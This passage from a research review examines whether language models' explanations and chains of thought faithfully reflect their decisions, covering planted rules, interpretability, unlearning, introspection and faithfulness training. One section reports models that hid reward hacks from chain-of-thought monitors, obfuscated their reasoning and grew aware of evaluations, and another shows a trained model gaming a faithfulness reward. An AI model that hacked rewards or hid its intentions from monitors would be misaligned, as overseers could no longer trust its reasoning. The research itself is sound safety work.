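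The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character. The training examples did not include the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because a character was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

Fine-tuning might not teach a rule exactly, so the researchers also had each model make 50 new choices per character and statistically estimated the weights behind them. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models therefore couldn't infer their preferences from their earlier choices.

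The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so they are informative but often wrong about a particular attribute. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

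This is evidence against Sarkar's view that a model asked for its reasons can only make up something plausible. The models' reports contained information about their decision rules that they couldn't have guessed or found in the prompt. But the models may not have got this information by examining their own workings. Learning to choose as Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth as someone who likes small condos. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open.

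Natural decision rules may also be harder to report than planted ones. Each planted rule consists of five numbers that apply in the same way to every choice, whereas a model assessing loan applications might weigh income differently for different applicants. Plunkett and colleagues tested 100 new characters without planted rules. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 before training on correct reports, and 0.71 and 0.70 after. However, common sense could help here, because a model that expects a character to prefer a certain kind of cereal can use that expectation both to choose the cereal and to explain the choice. The estimated weights also capture only the part of a decision that behaves like a weighted sum.

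### Tracing a sum and decoding a film director

When nobody has planted the rule, researchers have to look for the cause inside the model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic described how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum. Another worked out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

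That explanation is arithmetically correct and would suit a child learning to add, but it doesn't match the computation Anthropic found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method of adding.

In other cases from the same work, Claude's written steps matched its internal activity only some of the time. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity corresponding to the step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation.

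Failing to find a calculation doesn't prove that none took place. Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs hours to understand what they capture from a prompt of a few dozen words. In the addition case, the evidence that the two paths contributed to the answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that Claude did no carrying.

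Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate this kind of comparison. Their method first uses another language model to extract the concepts that an explanation cites. It then looks for each concept in the relevant part of the explaining model's internal activity. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts that pass:

$$F=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf 1\bigl[I(c_i)>0\bigr],$$

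where $c_1,\dots,c_p$ are the concepts and $I(c_i)$ is positive if the method finds that concept $c_i$ is present or has an influence.

They applied it to questions that require two facts in sequence. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first recall that Ingmar Bergman directed it and then that Bergman was Swedish. Suppose the model answers "Sweden" and cites Bergman in its explanation. The researchers take the model's internal activity at the last piece of the film's title, where earlier work had found the intermediate answer. They then use Patchscopes, a tool that has a language model put this activity into words. The explanation counts as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" appears in any of the resulting descriptions, and as unfaithful if it cites a name that the tool doesn't find. In one example, a model answered correctly but its explanation named the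 linguist Morris Halle, while the decoded activity pointed to Noam Chomsky.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model may recall the wrong director and then name that director in its explanation. The smallest model's explanations were faithful more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

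These percentages depend on how well the decoding works. Even when the models answered correctly, the researchers found the correct intermediate name in only 48–65% of cases. In the rest, the model may have associated *Persona* directly with Sweden, without going through Bergman, which would make an explanation that cites Bergman unfaithful. Alternatively, the tool may have missed the name, in which case a faithful explanation could fail the test.

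The tool may find a name that played no part in the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Bhan and colleagues also describe a version of their method for classification tasks that gives better evidence of a cause, because it changes the activity associated with a concept and measures the effect on the answer. Neither version penalizes omissions, so an explanation that cites one real influence and leaves out ten others gets a perfect score.

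### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

When a researcher deletes a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the knowledge in that sentence remains in the model's weights, and the model may still use it to reach the same answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the weights.

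Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by training the model to unlearn individual sentences from it. Suppose a model says that a copper spoon will conduct electricity and writes, "Copper is a metal. Metals conduct electricity." They train a copy of the model to make the content words of the second sentence less likely, changing only one set of weights in each layer, which earlier work had identified as a store of facts. They then ask the copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning. If its answer changes, they conclude that the model had been relying on the knowledge in that sentence. They repeat this with a fresh copy for every sentence, and count the chain of thought as faithful if at least one copy changes its answer.

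An answer could also change because the training damaged the model in general. To check for this, the researchers asked each altered copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, 95–99.5% of the answers stayed the same. Scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four multiple-choice datasets. The share of reasoning chains that counted as faithful ranged from 22% to 71%. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, this share was higher than the share of answers that changed when the researchers inserted a mistake into the written reasoning.

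Some chains will pass by accident, because removing any one of their sentences may change the answer. If removing an irrelevant sentence changes 3% of answers, a chain of five irrelevant sentences has about a 14% chance of passing, since $1-0.97^5\approx0.14$. By this rough calculation, all 16 results are higher than expected by accident, but the margin is small for Llama 3 8B on the StrategyQA questions, where 31% of chains pass and about 20% would be expected to pass by accident.

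The researchers consider their figures a lower bound on faithfulness, because a faithful chain may fail the test if the removal didn't work or if the model had a second route to the same answer. This seems right for failures, but some of the passes are also doubtful. In one of their examples, removing a sentence that simply stated the model's answer made that answer less likely. Removing it may suppress the answer without showing how the model reached it.

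The test is further limited to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, a restriction that Zaman and Srivastava also note in their work on hints. It therefore can't assess the reasoning on questions where writing it out changed the answer, which is where the written steps probably matter most.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of removing the step, or 0.27 excluding steps whose removal made the answer more likely. The step that readers find most convincing in a chain of thought is therefore often not the one that most affected the answer.

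### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

The planted-rule experiment didn't compare the models with an outside observer, so it couldn't show whether they had privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers without first writing the answers out, and trained other models to predict the same properties of those models' answers. Each model predicted itself better than the others could.

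Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then reporting the property it was asked about. This would be a kind of privileged access to the model's upcoming answer, but not to the reasons for it. The advantage also appeared mainly on simple tasks and didn't reliably extend to new kinds of task.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Two models with different training data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself, even without special access to its own states. They therefore tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing each model with a nearly identical one. A model's judgement that one sentence is more grammatical than another, for example, can be checked against the probabilities it gives the two sentences.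 The models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than their similarity to other models would predict. This agrees with the negative result Song and colleagues obtained when models judged their own temperature setting.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can learn to describe their internal activity. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable kind of input, such as the names of cities. An automated method had already produced descriptions of many features in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned several models on some of these descriptions, then had the models describe features that weren't in the training data.

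The table gives two scores for each model, both out of 100. The first measures how closely the model's descriptions matched the existing ones. The second comes from a harder test, in which the model described all of Llama's activity at a given word, and measures how well that description predicts when similar activity occurs.

| Model giving the description | Single features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
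| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training to align its activity with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

On the harder test, Llama 3.1 8B did clearly better than the larger Llama and scored more than twice as high as Qwen. But its close relative Llama 3 8B did just as well on both tests. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the models' internal activity. If so, any model that represents information in much the same way shares the advantage, which is privileged only in comparison with less similar models.

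They also trained models, including Qwen 3 8B itself and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how two kinds of change would affect Qwen's output. The first kind altered Qwen's internal activity while it completed a factual sentence. Qwen predicted the exact outcome in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama. The second kind removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. Qwen was right about the effect 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. Before training, Qwen was right only 9% of the time and rarely predicted that the hint would make a difference.

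The result with hints is especially relevant to explanations because models often fail to mention hints they have followed. But Qwen may again have benefited from silently working out its own answer, this time to the question without the hint. On these two tasks, the researchers also compared Qwen only with a model from another family, so a closely related model might have matched it here too.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, help explain why some tasks show privileged access and others don't. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own internal activity while it read the question, and others used a different model's activity on the same question.

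Across all questions, the target model's own activity had little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting that a question was hard for models in general. When only one of the two models answered correctly, the target's own activity gave better predictions on factual questions, by around 5%. It still had no advantage on mathematics.

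This suggests that privileged access is easiest to find where models differ. Which facts a model remembers depends on its particular training, so another model's memory is a poor guide. Most capable models will have difficulty with the same equations and classify the same sentences as ungrammatical, so another model can judge these nearly as well as the model itself. The modest advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations fits this pattern, because it came from cases such as two models predicting an employee's departure for different reasons.

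Other differences between the studies matter too. Comparing a model with a close relative is a much harder test than comparing it with a model from another family. Most of the positive results came from models trained for the task, while the tests of grammar and temperature used models without such training. Information about the temperature may not have been inside the network. Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers show only that the relevant information exists in the model's activity, and the model might still be unable to put it into an explanation.

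The question is still open. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites studies including "Mechanisms of introspective awareness" (2026) and "Can LLMs introspect? A reality check" (2026).

### Testing the faithfulness tests

Known causes can also show whether faithfulness tests work. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they gave one copy of a model the false information that she is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

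A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs for which this happens a test's diagnosticity:

$$D=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf 1\bigl[F(u)>F(v)\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the faithful explanation, $v$ is the unfaithful one and $F$ is the score. Picking at random would give 0.5.

They checked seven tests on four tasks, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the results for fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna. The first four tests alter the chain of thought. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

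| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP, applied to chains of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Insert a word into the question | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No test beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, doing significantly better than chance in five of eight cases. Results often depended heavily on the model. Replacing the reasoning with dots usually identified the faithful explanation for Qwen, but for Gemma it usually favored the unfaithful one. On the multi-step reasoning task, no test did significantly better than chance.

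The scores near zero make the tests look worse than they are, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. Simulatability and the insertion test give each explanation one of only a few possible scores, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie. If ties counted as half, a test that always tied would score 0.5. Finer scoring made a large difference in the dots test, which scored 0.008 for Qwen when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 on the same questions when they measured the change in the answer's probability.

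The simulatability result also has little bearing on the experiments in which observers predict a model's answers to new cases, because Zaman and Srivastava had the observer predict the answer to the original question. Both explanations lead to "no", so they help the observer equally. A follow-up question would distinguish them, because someone who reads that Rihanna is a lawyer will expect the model to say "yes" when asked whether she is one.

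The pairs of explanations may also be flawed. The researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the false information instead of using the models' own, and the models didn't always adopt that information. In a task based on analogies between capital cities, the models found the supposedly faithful explanation more likely than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of cases, so a test's low score there may be due to the pairs. But in the fact-checking task, the models adopted the false information almost every time, and three of the tests still did worse than chance with Gemma.

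If different tests measured the same underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026; also a chapter of Sun's thesis) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they had a model write several chains of thought and scored them with one test. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring chain, in some runs also training it to avoid the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated the trained model with the other tests.

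Training on tests that alter the written reasoning raised scores on Tutek and colleagues' weight-removal test in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the weight-removal test raised scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 cases. Training on one test that alters the written reasoning raised scores on another less often, in 96 of 144 cases. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests may conflict, because the mistake test rewards answers that change when the reasoning changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards answers that stay the same when only the wording changes.

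Sun and colleagues conclude that weight removal is the better target for training, but the gains were small. Training on the dots test raised the weight-removal score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.04 on one dataset, and training directly on weight removal raised it by only about 0.05.

Scores that rise together might also reflect something other than faithfulness. In one example, a model was told that rest is beneficial and asked for a good way to improve health. It chose a spa trip, but its reasoning cast doubt on whether spas improve health. After training, it chose the same answer and justified it by citing the benefits of rest. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but it could still be a rationalization. Training also raised the models' accuracy on that dataset by 6 to 8% on average. If it made them more confident as well, the probability of the original answer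 would start higher and could fall further when researchers damage the reasoning, which would raise the score on several tests at once.

Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement between the tests, not their validity. Zaman and Srivastava did not include weight removal among the seven tests they tried on edited models, so researchers have yet to evaluate it in a comparison where they know which explanation is faithful.

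## Training models to explain themselves faithfully

To train a model to explain itself faithfully, researchers have to measure what influences that particular model's answers, then reward it for reporting those influences. They cannot write the correct explanations in advance, as they can the answers to equations, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's.

### Rewarding a mention when the word mattered

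Cheah and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. As in the insertion tests, they insert something into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. The model then sees the altered question with its new answer and writes an explanation, and a program searches the explanation for the insertion. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

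$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model writes 16 explanations for each altered question, and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. Half of the insertions in the data are influential, so a model that mentions every insertion or none earns the reward only half the time.

The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In some runs they inserted random words, such as "smilingly", and in others someone's opinion favoring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The training questions came from e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. The table shows the Phi-CCT (the correlation between influence and mention) before and after training, on new questions from those datasets and on questions from two datasets the models hadn't trained on.

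| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets: before | After | Unseen datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training clearly changed what the models disclosed, but with random words little of the improvement carried over to unseen datasets. Qwen's 0.691 with opinions is much more impressive, though a simple rule might explain it. The opinion always favors a wrong answer, so a model that gives that answer has usually been swayed by it. A model can therefore score well by mentioning the opinion whenever its answer matches. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could apply the same rule to any dataset, but there is no similar rule for random words.

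Models trained on one kind of insertion improved little on the other. Cheah and colleagues note one exception, a Phi-CCT of 0.178 for Llama, which they take as a hint that the model had learned a general link between influence and disclosure. Their text and results table are inconsistent about whether this model was trained on random words or on opinions. Qwen showed no comparable gain on the familiar datasets, whichever kind of insertion it was trained on.

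### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

The same researchers also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether a given insertion had changed their answer. On new questions from the familiar datasets, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the actual changes rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from about zero to 0.59 for opinions.

When the researchers asked these models to explain their answers, the models still did not name the influences they had learned to detect. They often wrote something generic, such as that the word did not affect their decision.

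In the experiments with planted hints, a model whose explanation leaves out a hint may still be able to report the hint's influence when asked directly. Most explanations a model learns from were written by people about things other than the model, so training has rarely required it to use information about what influenced its answer in its explanations.

Training on one-word answers may simply have made the models worse at writing explanations. Cheah and colleagues raise the concern that it could cut explanations short, but say they neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. The skill of detecting influences also transferred poorly to unseen datasets, where Qwen's predictions correlated with the actual changes at only 0.12 for random words and 0.13 for opinions.

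### Training on an observer's predictions

An explanation can mention a word in the question without showing how that word affected the model's answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought if it lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

In one version, the original question contains a hint and the changed question doesn't. The model reasons through the original question and answers it. A second language model reads the reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to say explicitly that the hint influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the second model to predict correctly. Training then makes the successful chains more likely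 and the failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

In one test question, a woman who ate the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view, argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The model still defers to the user's view, but its explanation now discloses this. Hase and Potts intended this result, since their method rewards a model for disclosing its reasons whether or not they are good.

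Before training, the observer caught 12% of the cases in which a hint changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on the SNLI sentence pairs. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the cases where the hint made no difference. Across four datasets with hints, a score that combines both kinds of error improved by 31 to 48 points. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only a point or two.

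Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the researchers would test its reasoning helped, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while the average with rewriting was 133, so more disclosure doesn't require more text.

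Larger models weren't more faithful before training. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B both scored 35 on hints that the researchers had kept out of training. After training, the larger model scored 70 and the smaller one 61.

The method helped much less with hints that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favor of an option but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. The negative hints changed the model's answers nearly as often (18% of the time, compared with 22%), so the model ignoring them doesn't fully explain the difference. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' general difficulty with negation.

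Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary follow-up questions that another language model had written, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" in the original question. They kept only the follow-ups on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so that the observer would need the chain of thought. Training raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the chain of thought. On a fifth dataset, a broad knowledge exam, accuracy did not improve. Training models to disclose hints didn't help with ordinary follow-ups, or vice versa.

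### Training on a single decisive word

Reinforcement learning isn't the only option. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built explanations for a model to imitate. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the word's influence as

$$\text{influence}(w)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w}),$$

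where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $x$ is the text and $x_{-w}$ is the text without the word $w$. In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". They used it to write the three kinds of explanation that Madsen and colleagues had tested, by naming the word, blanking it out or replacing it ("I love waking up early").

They trained two models from the Tulu 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations at a time. An explanation passed if editing the text accordingly changed the model's answer. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and kind of explanation. For example, the rate rose from 12% to 30% when the 7B model named the decisive word in social media posts. Training the models on correct labels instead of explanations mostly had little effect or lowered the pass rate.

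The 30% pass rate is close to the best that any method of naming one word could have achieved, because many answers don't depend on a single word. In a sample of these posts, removing the most influential word changed the 7B model's answer only 34% of the time. With two possible labels, an answer changes when its probability falls below one half, so if removing any single word can change it, removing the most influential one will.

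Learning to name the decisive word helped on other tasks. After training on the posts, the 13B model's pass rate rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news headlines. The model also improved at two kinds of explanation it hadn't practised, blanking out and rewriting text. Training on those two kinds, however, gave little benefit on unfamiliar tasks.

Doi and colleagues ask whether the models had merely learned a trick for passing the test. They note that the model named words like "hate" and "love" in posts but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so it wasn't repeating a fixed list. But it may still have learned which words usually matter in such texts instead of which words influenced it. Most people, for example, would also pick "hate" as the decisive word in a complaint about mornings. One way to find out would be to train the model on the words that influenced a different model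 and see whether it improved as much.

### Improving the explanation and leaving the model alone

*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves explanations without retraining the model. It gives the model a hint that contradicts an explanation, and scores the explanation higher if the model's prediction changes. For example, if the explanation is that a patient's age decided the diagnosis, the hint might be that his age has no bearing on it. To raise this score, FaithLM repeatedly revises both the explanation and the prompt that asks for it.

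On three datasets and several models, this produced explanations that scored higher than ordinary self-explanations and agreed more closely with human-written reasons. Agreement with human reasons is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Chuang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the score distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But a contrary hint adds a new statement to the prompt, and models often follow hints. A prediction might change because the model deferred to the hint, even if the original explanation was wrong about what had mattered. Searching for the highest score could then favor explanations whose contradictions are especially persuasive.

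### Has the model become faithful?

A high score after training is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score before it, because training may have taught the model to satisfy the scoring rule. In one example from Cheah and colleagues, Remy was in a hurry to give directions and "cut to the chase", and the question is what Remy will want to do next. A model chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy wouldn't worry about making the directions accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word, even though it contradicts the model's answer.

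Cheah and colleagues checked for cheating. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion, but copied no more of the question than before. A subtler problem is that the researchers determined which insertions were influential before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. If training altered the model's decisions, an explanation could earn a reward for describing the old model correctly while being wrong about the new one.

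Hase and Potts' results are harder to explain as a trick, because their trained model rarely cited a hint that hadn't influenced it. It can't have been citing hints indiscriminately, but it might still have relied on clues available to an outsider, such as how hard the question looked. Comparing its disclosures with those of another model shown the same question and answer would help settle this, much as Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with substitutes.

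Plunkett and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can improve more than a test score. They planted decision rules for different characters, and training on correct reports for some characters made the reports for others more accurate. Nobody has shown a comparable gain for free-text explanations of ordinary decisions, where the causes are unknown. The failures to transfer suggest that present methods mostly teach a model to disclose particular kinds of influence, which could still be useful to a developer who knows which influences to worry about.

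### Pressure in the other direction

Much of the training developers do for other purposes can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. The clearest cases involve reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to score well without doing the task as intended. Models sometimes write about these shortcuts openly in their chains of thought, which can tempt developers to penalize that reasoning.

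In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained models under pressure from a monitor that read their reasoning. According to *CoT Monitoring*, light pressure could produce more capable and better-behaved models, but with too much pressure, the models kept taking shortcuts and hid their intentions.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model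 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number left out of the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number openly discussed would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have been misled into thinking that hacking had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

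*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how penalizing only a model's final answer can also obscure its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* found that a length penalty pushed a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. The proposed explanation is that such problems arise when rewards conflict with writing down the reasoning the task needs.

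These results are consistent with the successes of Hase and Potts, who rewarded models for admitting an influence instead of punishing them for it. A related method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains a model on rewritten reasoning that acknowledges its reliance on a hint. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this method reduced undetected reward hacking from 88% to 6%. In Hase and Potts' comparison, it raised their combined score by 5 points, while their method raised it by 27. But a developer who used either method and then punished the model for what it admitted would be training it to stop making such admissions.

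Anthropic has also accidentally trained on its models' reasoning more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people may now mistake deliberate misbehavior for an honest error, because the reasoning that would have revealed the intention is misleading. Later models could learn to produce misleading reasoning too if developers start their training from an affected model's reasoning. However, the article says Anthropic relies little on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe.

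### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic's statement that it had no viable test of faithfulness comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July of that year, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere had already asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, according to the technology news site TNW (2026).

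Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect a particular kind of behavior, such as cheating. It is narrower than faithfulness, because reasoning that always reveals cheating is highly monitorable even if it misreports how the model chose between two honest answers.

On this narrower measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does worse than the previous model, Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, reports that monitoring the model's reasoning is substantially less effective than it was for Sol. Astra is much better at doing things without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes when it does reason in writing. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability* had listed reasons to expect a decline, including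 accidental training pressure and larger models' lower reliance on written reasoning.

Tests can also be developed too late. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

Anthropic has begun to examine models' internal activity as well as what they write. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. A judge then rates how clearly those signs connect to something the model did. The connection was clear enough to count in 43% of the test conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score includes these cases whether or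 not the model says it suspects a test. To measure faithfulness, Anthropic would have to report how often the model's explanation of its choice omits the suspicion.

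## Tests of whether explanations suit their intended readers

Most tests of tailored explanations use questions about the world, such as why the sky is blue, so they can measure audience fit but not faithfulness. A model that explains the sky badly to children will probably also explain its own decisions badly to them, but these tests don't check that directly.

### A busy reader and a careful one

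Zhu and colleagues based an experiment on their example of hurried and careful bicycle shoppers. They gave four language models 1,000 commonsense questions with the answers, and asked each model to explain the answers to a busy reader and to a reader who wanted detail. One question describes three of ten apples falling from a tree, leaving "X apples", and asks what this is an example of; the answer is a math problem. ChatGPT's explanation for the busy reader was that "it involves counting and determining the new quantity of apples", while its explanation for the other reader mentioned subtracting 3 from 10 to find how many were left.

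The researchers wrote 68 prompts to compare three techniques: naming a feature of the text ("in short") instead of describing the reader, casting the model as a helpful assistant, and asking for a complete sentence instead of ending the prompt with "because". Asking for a complete sentence had the most consistent effect, making explanations longer and more abstract. The effects of the other two techniques varied with the model and the reader.

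They scored the results automatically. Lexical scores cover length, repetition and variety of vocabulary. Semantic scores cover how concrete the words are and how closely the text resembles a human-written explanation. Pragmatic scores estimate how acceptable and how convincing the explanation is. For convincingness, an older language model called RoBERTa reads a question and its answer and fills in "yes" or "no" after "Is this choice convincing?" If $y_1$ is the weight it gives to "yes" without the explanation and $y_2$ the weight with it, the score is

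$$C=\tfrac12\,(y_2-y_1+1),$$

so 0.5 means that the explanation made no difference. ChatGPT's apple explanation scored 0.571 in the busy version and 0.523 in the detailed one.

The two larger models, ChatGPT and Cohere's Command, changed their text for the two readers under nearly every prompt, while Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B changed little. On average, the detailed explanations were longer and RoBERTa rated them more convincing. However, no busy people read the explanations, and a model that padded its answers whenever the prompt contained the word "detailed" would also score differently in the two situations. RoBERTa's ratings also don't account for who the reader is or how much time they have.

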